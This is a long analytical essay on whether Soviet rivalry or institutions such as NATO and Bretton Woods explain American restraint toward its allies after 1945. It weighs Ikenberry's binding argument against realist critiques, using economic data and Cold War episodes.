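# Did the Soviet Threat or Institutional Design Restrain American Power After 1945?

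## What was American restraint, and why does it need explaining?

The United States came out of the Second World War far stronger than any of its future allies, and over the following decades it mostly bargained with them. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and a security alliance with Japan. It kept troops in Western Europe and Japan and expected to lead, but it also argued with its allies, gave way to them on some things and accepted rules that applied to itself. Political scientists call this conduct restraint, and they disagree about its cause. Some credit the institutions, which they say limited American power and reassured weaker states. Others say rivalry with the Soviet Union made allies too valuable to mistreat. Most of the institutions have outlasted the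 Soviet Union, so the disagreement bears on how any leading state is likely to behave when it has no equal.

### The American position in 1945

Between 1938 and 1945, American output grew by more than 80 percent, while French output fell by almost half. The figures below are from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, in billions of dollars at 1990 prices.

| | GDP in 1938 | GDP in 1945 | American GDP in 1945 as a multiple |
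|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 1,474 | |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 343 | 4.3 |
| Britain | 284 | 331 | 4.5 |
| Germany | 351 | 310 | 4.8 |
| Japan | 169 | 144 | 10.2 |
| France | 186 | 101 | 14.6 |
| Italy | 141 | 92 | 16.0 |

The American economy was larger than the other six combined. Part of this lead was temporary, because Germany and Japan had collapsed in 1945 and the gap was bound to narrow as they recovered.

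The United States made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1945, supplied over a third of its exports and held roughly two thirds of its gold reserves, according to the National WWII Museum's *Great Responsibilities and New Global Power*. Popular histories sometimes mistakenly apply the one-half figure to all world output. Meltzer (1991), in *U.S. Policy in the Bretton Woods Era*, puts the American share of the world's monetary gold higher, at about three quarters at the start of the Bretton Woods system, which fixed other currencies to the dollar after the war. On either figure, other governments had little gold with which to back a currency.

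The military balance was less one-sided. Harrison counts 11.4 million Americans under arms in 1945, against 12.1 million in the Soviet forces and 5.1 million in the British. The United States alone had the atomic bomb, and kept its monopoly until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949 (National Security Archive, *Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, 2019). But the arsenal was small for most of that time. The Department of Energy (1993) lists two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947, fifty in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The United States therefore led the Soviet Union economically and in nuclear weapons, but not in numbers of soldiers. It led Britain, France, Italy, and occupied Germany and Japan in more or less everything.

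### Dominate, abandon or build

In *After Victory* (2000), a study of the settlements that followed great wars from 1648 onwards, the political scientist John Ikenberry describes such an advantage as a windfall with three broad uses. The winner can dominate, using its material strength to prevail in every quarrel over who gets what. It can abandon the others, going home and leaving them to their disputes. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states accept as worth belonging to.

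The last course only works if the winner can persuade weaker states that it will not switch to one of the other two. European governments in 1945 had reason to worry about both. They could read the production figures, and they remembered that after the First World War the American Senate had rejected membership in the League of Nations, which an American president had designed.

Ikenberry finds it puzzling that both the United States and weaker states agreed to rules after 1945. A state at the peak of its power gives something up by agreeing to rules, because it would win most disputes without them. In return, rules made at that point may still favour it after its lead has shrunk. Weaker states take a risk by tying themselves closely to a much stronger one, and if they expect its power to fade, they might do better to wait and bargain later.

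The expense of occupying rich democracies and extracting wealth from them probably explains why the United States did not conquer Western Europe. A sensible government would avoid that expense whatever its rivals or treaties. But a much stronger state can also dictate the terms of loans to its partners, close its market to them, ignore their objections or threaten to leave. Expense is a weaker reason to avoid these smaller measures because they are cheaper, so American restraint in using them needs another explanation.

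Scholars disagree about how much restraint there was. Ikenberry grants that Washington tried to lock other states into the new institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2025) goes much further in *The Rules-Based International Order*. He argues from the record that the American government did not set out in the 1940s to build a liberal order, and that the institutions mattered much less than their admirers think.

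### What counts as restraint

A useful definition of restraint should not assume that either the Soviet threat or institutional design caused it. Restraint can be defined as a strong state's choice not to use its full power to dominate, exploit or abandon weaker partners. Because restraint is a choice, a state that would like to bully its allies but lacks the means does not count. Four kinds of conduct are evidence of restraint, though some are stronger evidence than others.

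Consultation is the most direct sign of restraint. The leading state shows restraint if it asks its allies before it decides, rather than just telling them afterwards, and if their answers sometimes change the decision. *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005) uses the term "voice opportunities" for the regular channels through which foreign governments can influence how Washington uses its power.

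Another form of restraint is accepting rules that also bind the country that makes them. Signing an agreement is weak evidence of such restraint, as the history of the dollar shows. Under the Bretton Woods agreement, the United States had to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. On paper this limited American policy, because issuing too many dollars would drain the country's gold. In practice, Meltzer reports that foreign central banks came under pressure not to ask for gold as foreign holdings of dollars grew, and that there is little evidence that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, ran its monetary policy to suit the fixed exchange rates. By 1971 the system had collapsed. The rule did constrain American policy somewhat, since successive administrations went to some trouble to avoid devaluing. But it did so less than the text of the agreement suggests, which becomes clear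 only from what happened when compliance became difficult.

Forgoing coercion is harder to observe. Coercion includes threats to withdraw troops, cut off aid or block an ally's exports. A state that is much stronger than its allies seldom has to make such threats, because they anticipate them and give way first. An absence of threats may therefore reflect either restraint or thorough domination. The clearest evidence of restraint comes from cases in which an ally refused something Washington badly wanted and Washington let the refusal stand.

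The last measure is whether a state bears more than its share of the costs, and by this measure American conduct looks generous. The Marshall Plan put more than $13 billion into rebuilding Western Europe. The United States also tolerated discrimination against its own exports to help Europe recover, and between 1950 and 1970 it spent on average nearly 10 per cent of its GDP on defence. However, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, point out that the Soviet Union also ended up bearing a disproportionate share of its own alliance's costs. Soviet treatment of Hungary and Czechoslovakia was plainly not restrained. A leader may bear more than its share because it wants strong partners or obedient ones, so unequal costs are weak evidence of restraint unless at least one of the other measures also indicates it.

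In American debates, "restraint" also has another meaning, easily confused with this one. Stephen Walt's *Envisioning a U.S. Foreign Policy of Restraint* uses the word for a grand strategy of intervening less abroad. The two meanings can conflict. An American government that brought all its troops home from Europe might count as restrained in Walt's sense, while its allies would call this abandonment.

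### Allies and everyone else

The puzzle concerns allies, chiefly the industrial democracies of Western Europe and Japan. American conduct elsewhere was often unrestrained. In 1953 the CIA helped overthrow the government of Iran, and in the 1960s and 1970s American aircraft dropped millions of tons of bombs on Indochina. The political scientist Charles Glaser (2019) complains that the concept of a "liberal international order" focuses on relations among its members and has little to offer on relations with states outside it. His objection is fair if the order is treated as a description of world politics. But a focus on members is right for the narrower question of why the United States treated its partners as it did, as long as the answer is not taken as a verdict on American foreign policy as a whole.

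The Rio Treaty of 1947 made most of Latin America a formal ally of the United States, but American troops still landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Any explanation of American restraint therefore has to recognize that a treaty alone did not guarantee it.

### The two explanations

The institutional explanation is that rules and organisations restrained the United States by making it harder to dominate or abandon weaker states. Its central idea is institutional binding, in which a strong state reassures weaker ones by entering commitments that limit its freedom and are hard to leave. Ikenberry, the main author of this explanation, argues that democracies are especially good at binding themselves, and that the logic of the Western commitments predated the Cold War and was at least partly independent of it. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's book,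 Randall Schweller called the book a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that institutions bind powerful states.

According to the threat explanation, restraint came from competition with the Soviet Union. Washington needed allies who were strong and loyal, and an ally with a grievance might drift into neutrality or worse. Most of the authors who lean this way are realists, members of a school that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them:

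- Kenneth Waltz gave the school its standard modern theory in 1979, and in it international institutions have little weight of their own.
- John Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that without the Cold War Europe would slide back towards rivalry.
- Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise to offset the United States.
- Walt (2000), in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, asked why other states had so far made no serious attempt to do this, and urged self-restraint on Washington.
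- Glaser thinks that ordinary theories of threat and alliance account for NATO's cohesion in the Cold War, with no need for the concept of a liberal order.
- David Skidmore, writing in 2005, traced the later American habit of acting alone to the loss of the Soviet rival more than to the outlook of one president.

Few of these people think only one cause was at work. Ikenberry describes two bargains behind the American order. In the realist one, the United States gave allies protection and access to its markets in return for their support against the Soviet Union. In the liberal one, allies accepted American leadership in return for the United States following the rules. He concedes that without the Cold War a formal Atlantic alliance might not have emerged as it did, though he thinks the United States and Europe would probably have made some security arrangement anyway. The main question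 is whether either cause would have produced restraint by itself, and especially whether the institutions could have done so without the Soviet threat.

### Why 1991 is the natural test

Both camps describe the change of 1991 in terms of poles. Ikenberry and colleagues adopt the usual definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the world's resources and excels in every main component of power: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent organisation. Bipolarity means there are two such states, and unipolarity means there is one. Scholars largely agree that the world had at least four poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. These terms describe only capabilities, not whether a single pole rules, leads or ignores other states, so Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish unipolarity from terms like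 "empire" and "hegemony".

The Soviet Union counted as one of the two poles mainly because of its army and, after 1949, its nuclear weapons. Its output in 1945 was less than a quarter of America's, and analysts argued throughout the Cold War over whether it had the full set of capabilities expected of a pole. The United States produced a little over half of the great powers' combined GDP in 1945, by Harrison's figures, and 46 per cent in 2006, by those of Ikenberry and colleagues, which cover a slightly different set of countries. The American economic lead was therefore about as large at both dates, and the big difference was that by 2006 the United States had no peer rival.

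During the Cold War, the Soviet threat and the institutions were both present, and either could explain American restraint, so restraint in those years is not enough to tell which was responsible. The Soviet collapse removed the threat but left NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the alliance with Japan in place. If institutions restrained the United States, its conduct towards allies should have stayed much the same after 1991 on all four measures. If the Soviet threat did, consultation, rule-keeping and willingness to pay should have declined, and coercion should have become more common.

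The fall of the Soviet Union is an imperfect test because it removed a threat to the allies as well as a rival to the United States. The allies needed American protection less just as Washington needed them less, so either side could have gained bargaining power. Some allies, such as South Korea, still had a dangerous neighbour. Organisations can also outlast their purpose by years because they have staffs, budgets and habits. A decade of continuity would therefore be weaker evidence for the institutional explanation than it looks, whereas a rapid collapse of restraint would have been strong evidence against it.

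## How are institutions supposed to restrain a dominant state?

In 1945, no court or police force could have made the United States keep a promise to Britain or France. Anyone who argues that institutions restrained American power must therefore explain why Washington would want to make such promises and why weaker governments would believe them. Ikenberry gives his fullest answer in *After Victory*. He had already used the same argument in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) against realists who expected the Western alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat disappeared.

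### The bargain after a great war

Ikenberry argues that a state newly dominant after winning a great war does better if weaker states accept its leadership willingly. If it relied on threats or payment, it would have to use them again in every dispute, and governments that feared domination or abandonment would keep their distance, arm themselves or look for other partners.

The winner offers to limit how it uses its power, and in return the weaker states agree to stay in an order whose rules the winner has largely written.

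Institutional limits are supposed to lower what Ikenberry calls the "returns to power", the extra benefits a state gets from being stronger than others. He takes the idea from constitutions. A party that wins an election can govern for a few years, but it cannot confiscate the losers' property or cancel the next election. The losers accept the result because their losses are limited and temporary.

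A tariff dispute between a large economy and a small one shows how this might work between states. Without rules, the large economy can threaten to close its market, and the small one gives way because it would suffer far more. If both have accepted a ceiling on tariffs and a panel that hears complaints, size matters less. It still matters somewhat, because the large economy probably had more say over where the ceiling was set. Ikenberry also treats the returns to power as a matter of degree, and he says no actual settlement has fully matched his model.

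The United States offered other states more than limits on its own power. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of a later book by Ikenberry, describes American protection and support for open markets as "services" to them. This makes it harder to tell whether the allies consented because they valued the limits on American power or because they valued the protection and put up with the power. The more they feared the Soviet Union, the more the protection was worth to them.

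### Three attempts at the bargain

The peacemakers of 1648 and 1713 mostly dealt with dangerous concentrations of power by dividing and balancing power. Ikenberry finds the first serious use of binding institutions in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon, when Britain was the leading state. The powers discussed a general guarantee of one another's security, but it failed. He blames this mainly on the lack of democracy among them, since other states could not rely on the promises of an autocrat like Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose personal and eccentric foreign policy changed with his mood.

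By 1919 the main Western victors were democracies, and European leaders wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities. Conditions were better still in 1945 because the American lead was much larger. The settlement that followed fits his model best.

These cases give the institutional explanation only modest support. The bargain succeeded once in three attempts, and Ikenberry has to attribute one of the failures largely to a president's personality. The United States soon faced the Soviet Union after the successful attempt in 1945, but it had no comparable rival in 1919. Ikenberry can answer that the larger American lead in power made the difference in 1945, but because the lead and the rival appeared at nearly the same time, the comparison cannot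 separate their effects.

### Why a winner would want limits

The winning state accepts institutional limits partly because it expects its power to decline. Ikenberry describes the leading state as "sitting on a declining power base" in a passage of *After Victory* that Henry Nau quotes in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Such a state may give up some immediate gains for rules that will outlast its lead.

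A large lead makes this trade easier. A state that is far ahead can give up more in the short term and has more to offer in return. Weaker states also have more to fear from it, and so more reason to want limits on its power. Even a leader with no enemies might want to lock in good terms before its lead shrank, so expected decline is the part of Ikenberry's argument that is most independent of the threat explanation.

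But the motive for restraint depends on how long officials in the leading state expect its lead to last. In 2005 Ikenberry wrote that American officials would have an incentive to reduce their commitments to a shared order only if they thought unipolarity would last forever. "Forever" seems too strong, because a president who faces an election in two years may treat a lead expected to last thirty years as if it were permanent. Expected decline restrains a leading state only if its officials are patient and expect the decline fairly soon.

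A state that wants to preserve its advantages would prefer rules that bind only other states. It accepts limits on its own conduct to get others to sign, so it has reason to accept as few as it can. Expected decline therefore explains why a leading state would want institutions better than it explains why that state would accept much restraint from them.

### Why weaker states might believe the promise

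A state strong enough to dominate its partners can also break its promises to them. Ikenberry argues that its promises can still be credible because its government is democratic, its partners have ways to influence its decisions ("voice opportunities"), and leaving an institution becomes harder over time.

Democracies make foreign policy largely in public. Legislators hold hearings and newspapers report disagreements, so other governments can usually see a change of policy coming. In the United States, power is also spread across many offices. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, argue that this gives allies many places to press their case. Allies that can object before a decision is made have less reason to fear domination. Deudney and Ikenberry think American leadership could be so consensual because the United States lacked a centralised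 machine for foreign policy, a lack that some realists had criticised.

Openness can also make a promise less reliable. The Senate that kept the United States out of the League of Nations was part of the same open system, and any election can bring in a government that dislikes its predecessors' commitments. Allies may see the change coming without being able to prevent it.

This is why the difficulty of leaving an institution matters so much to the argument. Deudney and Ikenberry point out that, besides promising to defend one another, NATO members planned their forces together, set up international military commands and created a standing process for political decisions, partly to make the alliance hard to leave. European governments did something similar in the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries that had been essential for making war.

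Institutions of this kind can become harder to leave as they age. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry thinks that officials and governments build their routines around them, and that alternatives become steadily harder to put in their place. He rejects the view that institutions are merely contracts that states can drop when they no longer save trouble. Social scientists call this process path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones harder. An American president who wanted to leave NATO after twenty years would have had to replace bases, war plans and working relationships that did not exist when the treaty was signed.

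Nau objects that institutions are not the main cause, even on Ikenberry's own account. In that account, whether a binding order appears depends on how unequal the states are and whether they are democracies, so these two conditions seem to explain most of the outcome. Nau also points to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, where Moscow made extensive use of durable institutions. They did not stop it from sending tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia. An institution that is hard to leave can trap weak states as easily as it restrains strong ones. Ikenberry would agree that democracy makes the difference, but then his explanation is about institutions among democracies, and democracy may matter more than the institutions.

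### What Ikenberry concedes to the threat explanation

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry grants that the Cold War reinforced cooperation among the industrial democracies, so he puts much weight on what happened after 1991. In their 1999 article, he and Deudney concede that the Soviet threat provided much of the political impetus for NATO, but they add that the alliance's keenest advocates also wanted to keep the Western Europeans from threatening one another and to tie the United States to Europe.

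He goes further in his 2005 article, *Power and liberal order*, where he doubts that the alliance would have emerged as it did without the Cold War and adds that it probably would not have been so intense or so formal. This is a significant concession, even if he is right that the two sides would have made some security arrangement anyway. The formal and intense parts of NATO, such as its joint commands and shared planning, made it hard to leave. If the Soviet threat produced these, it also produced much of the binding. A looser arrangement might have kept Americans and Europeans talking without restraining Washington very much.

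In the same article, Ikenberry writes of the postwar bargain with Europe that "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal". He means that Washington got a good deal, because it anchored Western Europe in an American-led order while giving up little of its own freedom. But if the restraints were minimal, they cannot explain much American restraint. He could reply that habits of consultation influenced American policy more than the formal rules did. That is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from binding commitments to voice opportunities, which an American government can ignore much more easily.

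Ikenberry also accepts, as the threat explanation does, that a rival affects how a leader bargains. When there is only one pole, weaker states lose their exit option and cannot credibly threaten to form an opposing coalition. He says such a threat would give the United States a reason to compromise. Without a competitor, he writes, "it is not clear what disciplines or renders predictable US power".

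In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry considers how the earlier book's arguments stand up to the Iraq War, the rise of China and the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. That assault is awkward for his theory because it came from the elected government of the leading democracy, and democracy was supposed to make the American promise more credible.

These concessions are about how the institutions began and how much they restrained Washington. They do not settle his claim that institutions can keep restraining a state after the original reason for them has gone.

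### Institutions and high stakes

Schweller's 2001 objection to binding, which Glaser took up in 2019, has five steps:

1. A powerful state will break a commitment if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.
2. Breaking a commitment damages the state's reputation and weakens rules that it may want others to follow. Many of these costs come later, and governments usually care less about later costs than about present gains.
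3. When the stakes are very high, the gains can be much larger than these costs. Glaser's examples are decisions to launch a major war, to coerce another state by military means or to start a crippling trade war.
4. Weaker states most need protection in exactly these situations.
5. Binding is therefore least reliable when weaker states need it most, so it cannot do much to reassure them.

An alliance exposes its weaker members to both dangers that Ikenberry describes. The leading state may abandon them if it decides that a war on their behalf isn't worth fighting. Or it may coerce them, which is easier if they host its troops.

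The third step seems hard to deny. No treaty clause would make an American president risk the destruction of American cities for an ally he had decided was not worth it. The fifth step is weaker, because partial reassurance is still useful. A government that thinks its protector has a one in ten chance of deserting it is better off than one that puts the chance at one in three, and it may plan quite differently.

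Schweller also argued that an institution cannot be both independent of strong states and able to bind them, because it binds only the weak if a strong state controls it and has no power over the strong otherwise. This argument is too simple. Elected governments usually obey courts, even though courts have no armies, because a government that disobeyed would lose the support of people it needs. An institution's ability to restrain the leading state likewise depends on whether anyone can impose serious consequences on that state for breaking the rules.

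### The German case

Glaser asks why, if binding worked so well, Western European governments did not rely on it to deal with West Germany. The American diplomat George Kennan was among those who favoured a purely European institution. Britain and France opposed this even before their fear of the Soviet Union had fully formed. They worried that a recovered and rearmed West Germany would be too strong for such an institution to restrain, and they wanted American power in Europe instead. Glaser adds that some of this worry returned at the end of the Cold War, and that governments again looked to NATO and the American power behind it, even though Western Europe already had a dense network of institutions.

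This is good evidence that two experienced governments, Britain and France, did not trust rules alone to restrain a potentially dominant neighbour. It does not show that they thought rules worthless, since they chose an institution backed by American troops. Deudney and Ikenberry cite the same German problem as evidence for binding. Both readings are partly right, because the two governments wanted an institution in which somebody had the power to enforce the bargain.

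But nobody had the power to enforce the bargain on the United States. If Britain and France doubted that institutions could restrain West Germany, they had even more reason to doubt that institutions could restrain a much stronger country. Glaser argues that they did not think the United States needed restraining. They judged its intentions to be benign, partly because it was a democracy and partly because it had long been reluctant to get involved in European security. They also wanted protection from their adversaries, and the alternatives to an alliance looked worse.

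America's record of staying out of Europe made domination seem less likely, but it also raised the fear of abandonment, since a country that had gone home after one war might do so again. The institutions may therefore well have done more to calm the fear of abandonment than the fear of domination. Garrisons and joint commands would not have stopped Washington from bullying an ally, but they made leaving slower, more visible and more embarrassing.

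Schweller also relies on benign intentions to explain the lack of resistance to American power after the Cold War. He says the industrial democracies had no reason to think that the United States would use its power for malign purposes. Nau replied that realists, including Schweller, usually expect great powers to expand when they can, so an appeal to good intentions borrows from a different theory. Schweller answered that the United States had in fact expanded its influence after the Cold War, and that he did not know how anyone could determine a country's "identity", the term Nau preferred. If good intentions reassured allies, the objection is incomplete without an explanation of where those intentions came from and why allies expected them to last.

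### How much does the institutionalist reply save?

One reply is that binding makes a commitment harder to break, even though a breach remains possible. Ikenberry's position is similar, since he claims only that institutions establish "some measure of restraint" on the leading state. Glaser partly agrees, accepting that alliances and trade organisations take time, money and political effort to create, and that even a powerful state may be unable to replace them quickly.

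Institutions increase what the leader loses by breaking a rule, but this changes its decision only when the gain from breaking the rule is larger than the old loss and smaller than the new one. A leader with little to gain would probably have complied anyway, and one with an enormous amount to gain will break the rule despite the added loss.

When national survival is at stake, there may be very few disputes in which a moderately stronger deterrent would change the decision. But the puzzle of American restraint mostly concerns smaller matters, such as loans and market access. The gains from bullying an ally over these were usually modest, so a moderately stronger deterrent could have changed many decisions. The reply therefore supports the institutional explanation for much of America's everyday conduct, but not the stronger claim that binding protected weaker states from domination or abandonment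 in a crisis.

Robert Jervis offers a different defence in his part of the exchange. He finds Schweller convincing about the moment of decision, but thinks institutions may already have changed what a government wants and is able to do by then. Officials get used to working with allies, and interest groups form that depend on cooperation. In one of his examples, postwar trade agreements lowered tariffs, which increased trade and, in turn, domestic support for still more trade.

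Institutions can also affect which weapons a country has. Jervis argues that West Germany never built nuclear weapons largely because NATO, including its nuclear planning group, met many of the country's needs for security and status. As a result, a German government in a crisis decades later would have no bomb to consider using. But this example concerns an ally, not the leading state. Jervis says that American power and insularity allow the United States to resist much of this influence, and that this is partly why he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

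Schweller replied that such an argument is very hard to disprove. Whenever a state broke the rules, Jervis could say that it would have broken them more often without the institution. Schweller suggested tracking how often members depart from an institution's norms over time. If Jervis is right, departures should become rarer, even while the leading state declines. If they become more common during a clear decline, the slow effects of institutions are probably small. The test is sensible, but evidence from the 1990s cannot settle the question, because the United States lost its rival without declining.

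The reply that breaking a rule hurts the leading state also leaves out why it does. Some of the harm is the trouble of replacing what the institution did. Much of the rest comes from other states, which may trust the leading state less, refuse it favours or stop supporting its policies. How much this hurts depends on how badly it wants their cooperation. A leading state that expects to decline may want that cooperation for later, but one with a peer rival wants it now, and breaking the same promise could hurt it far more than it would hurt a state with no rival.

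## How could a rival make a powerful state moderate toward its allies?

A leading state has more to lose from a quarrel with its allies when it has a peer rival. A rival could moderate such a state in four ways. It could make allies' wealth and territory more valuable, give allies an alternative to the alliance, leave less to quarrel about, and make voters more willing to pay. Those who credit the Soviet Union with American restraint often argue only that Washington needed its allies, but any of the four effects can be present without the others. For example, a leading state could need an ally's help and still treat it badly if the ally had no alternative.

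### Allies as a source of strength

An ally's wealth can become military strength for the whole alliance. In *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, the political scientist Joanne Gowa (1989) argues that trade can add to this strength, because it lets each country concentrate on what it produces most efficiently and spend some of the gain on its armed forces. Trade therefore improves a country's security when its partner is an ally and harms it when its partner is an adversary. Gowa calls these side effects "security externalities" and thinks they matter more to free trade agreements than the temptation to cheat, which most scholars had emphasised.

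Tariffs show how a rival could restrain a powerful state. A very large economy can sometimes gain by taxing imports, because foreign sellers with few other customers of that size have to cut their prices. The sellers lose more than the large economy gains. A government with no stake in its partners' strength would ignore their loss, but one that relied on them to provide troops against a common enemy would count part of the loss as its own and might decide against the tariff.

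American policy in the late 1940s fits this reasoning. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007) argue in *Dead Center* that the United States could not check Soviet and Chinese expansion with its own resources, so it looked to allies for troops and for places from which to deploy American forces. American leaders also thought that allies could withstand Soviet pressure only if their economies recovered quickly. Extracting money from France in 1948 would have weakened a country that Washington was paying to strengthen.

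The statistical evidence on trade is less clear. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, reports that earlier studies disagreed on whether military alliances increase trade between their members. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Hegemonic Globalization*, theorize that a dominant state can open trade even without a rival, by bringing other countries' policies closer together. In a database they compiled of 77,000 international agreements from 1800 to 2020, they found that dominant states spur treaty-making and that treaties tend to come before growth in trade between the signatories. But this is evidence about openness more than restraint, since a count of treaties does not show how willingly the weaker side signed.

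A state can also want strong allies without wanting to stay with them. *The Shadow of Exit from NATO* (Schuessler and Shifrinson 2019) shows that American governments in the 1950s regarded their leading role in Europe as temporary. President Eisenhower hoped that Western Europe would become a "third force" able to balance the Soviet Union by itself, and that American troops could then go home. He preferred to achieve this through the European Defense Community, a plan to merge the armies of France, West Germany and some of their neighbours.

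The French government stalled on the plan, partly because it suspected that the plan's success would mean an American withdrawal. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned that failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy, which his audience understood as a threat to leave. The French legislature rejected the plan the following August anyway, and American troops stayed. To make its allies stronger, Washington had threatened to abandon them during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. It then let the refusal stand, so the episode is evidence of both coercion and restraint.

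### The option to leave

During the Cold War, an ally that disliked American policy could at least hint at neutrality. Kupchan and Trubowitz note that Washington wanted worldwide alliances partly to stop its partners from drifting towards neutrality or the opposing bloc. The Soviet collapse removed this option. Ikenberry adds that failing to reach agreement then hurt the United States less than it hurt other countries, so Washington could more easily refuse a deal or act alone.

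An ally can have this kind of leverage without saying that it might leave, so the leverage is hard to document. In *Promises under Pressure*, Blankenship (2018) examines why the United States reassures allies when a firm promise to defend them gives up a useful bargaining tool, the threat of abandonment. He argues that an ally left in doubt may look for alternatives. He therefore expects a patron to reassure an ally more when the ally could credibly leave and its leaving would harm the patron. He counts both outright defection and small steps away from the alliance as exit.

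Blankenship tested this with data on American alliances between 1950 and 2010, using automated text analysis to find instances of reassurance, and with case studies of West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s. In the case studies, American officials reassured allies to discourage them from building nuclear weapons or improving relations with Moscow. This is fairly direct evidence that fear of losing allies affected American behaviour. But it concerns reassurance against abandonment, and a government can promise to defend an ally while ignoring its opinions.

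A rival also strengthens the patron's position. Blankenship found that Washington extracted large contributions from West Germany and South Korea in particular, because their exposed locations made them dependent on American protection. Soviet divisions near the West German border made West Germany more useful to the United States, but also increased its need for that protection. An ally gained leverage overall only if its usefulness grew more than its dependence.

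Foreign aid offers some evidence from outside the main alliances. Dunning's *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004) argues that Cold War donors could not credibly threaten to cut off dictators who refused democratic reforms, because they wanted the dictators' support. His reanalysis of an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997 found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy only after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, links aid to a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War, on average, though strategically important dictators could still resist change afterwards. These studies cover other donors as well as the United States, and few of the recipients resembled its NATO allies. Still, the change after the Cold War is consistent with the idea that a rival gives weak governments leverage. Many of those governments were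 dictatorships, so a patron's moderation towards them could be bad for the people they ruled.

The possibility that an ally will leave can also lead a powerful state to coerce it. In January 1963 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed Britain's entry into the European Economic Community, and a week later he signed a treaty of friendship with West Germany. President Kennedy told his advisers to consider whether de Gaulle might make a deal with the Russians and push the United States out of Europe. According to Schuessler and Shifrinson, Kennedy responded by threatening to withdraw American protection from West Germany. The West Germans affirmed their loyalty to NATO in a preamble they added to the treaty.

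Kennedy feared losing allies, but he was not gentle with West Germany, because it had more to lose from a break than he did. The Soviet Union also faced a peer rival, yet it sent tanks into Hungary when Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956. The risk of losing an ally moderates the leading state only if a concession would hurt it less than a threat or an invasion. To explain why this was true more often for Washington than for Moscow, we probably have to consider American democracy, or the fact that most of America's allies had joined willingly, as well as the Soviet threat.

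In *Cooperation among Democracies*, Risse-Kappen (1995) argues that the Western European and Canadian allies influenced American policy more than most analysts assume. He argues that liberal theories about how democracies deal with one another explain this influence better than theories of bargaining based on power. If he is right, some of the influence that looks like leverage from a possible exit was persuasion between governments that trusted each other.

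### A shared enemy

The United States did not have to coerce governments that already wanted to arm against the Soviet Union. Ikenberry says the members of the American system faced a more or less common threat in the Cold War. This made their security "indivisible", meaning that none could easily be safe while another was in danger. He adds that they accepted American power as legitimate because it served their common defence. After the attacks of September 2001, the main threats affected countries differently, and cooperation became harder to justify.

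In this case the leading state behaves well because it has less reason to behave badly and gives up little by behaving well. Whether this counts as restraint is debatable. An ally could be treated well for decades without learning how its patron would act in a serious disagreement. Skidmore, in *The Unilateralist Temptation in American Foreign Policy*, also suggests that other states tolerated American exemptions from the rules more readily under the Soviet threat, so a lack of complaints may partly reflect that tolerance.

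The governments involved in the quarrels of 1953 and 1963 all wanted to contain the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about who would supply the soldiers, control nuclear weapons and lead Europe. A shared enemy therefore explains the allies' agreement on basic aims better than it explains American concessions over how to pursue them.

### Voters and legislators

Restraint requires spending money and giving up some freedom of action, and American presidents needed Congress to approve much of it. A treaty needs approval from two thirds of the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties. Kupchan and Trubowitz argue that cooperation between the parties on foreign policy weakened after the Second World War and revived as the Soviet threat grew. President Truman's officials met resistance when they tried to sell European recovery on grounds other than the Soviet threat. Presenting the Marshall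 Plan as strategy rather than charity was key to winning Republican support.

The Soviet threat also made it politically dangerous to stray from the consensus. Anyone who wanted to bring the troops home risked looking soft on communism, while nuclear weapons made belligerence frightening. Kupchan and Trubowitz point to Barry Goldwater on the right and George McGovern on the left, who both lost presidential elections by wide margins.

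Anticommunism explains American spending and commitments better than it explains American consultation with allies. Fear of the Soviet Union gave voters a reason to support garrisons in Germany, but no obvious reason to want a president to give way to the French. They might even have resented allies who seemed less determined than they were. Anticommunism therefore mainly protected allies from abandonment.

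Kupchan and Trubowitz attribute the consensus to changes inside the United States as well as to Moscow: manufacturers in the Northeast wanted European customers, the South depended on exports of raw materials and acquired military bases, and economic growth eased class conflict. They trace the coalition to Franklin Roosevelt, who started building it to oppose Germany and Japan.

### Why Waltz thought allies were dispensable

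Kenneth Waltz's 1979 realist theory implies nearly the opposite. In a world of several roughly equal great powers, each needs its allies, because a defection could decide a war. In a bipolar world, the two leading states are so far ahead that no smaller state can change the balance much by switching sides, so each superpower depends mainly on its own efforts. As Blankenship summarises the point, weak states matter less in unequal alliances because their allegiance is less likely to affect the course of a war.

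Waltz thought a superpower in a bipolar world could overrule its allies. He saw an example in the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington used financial pressure to stop a British and French attack on Egypt. If he was right, bipolarity should produce less restraint than a world of several great powers. This is awkward for the threat explanation, because most of its supporters are realists who accept much of Waltz's theory.

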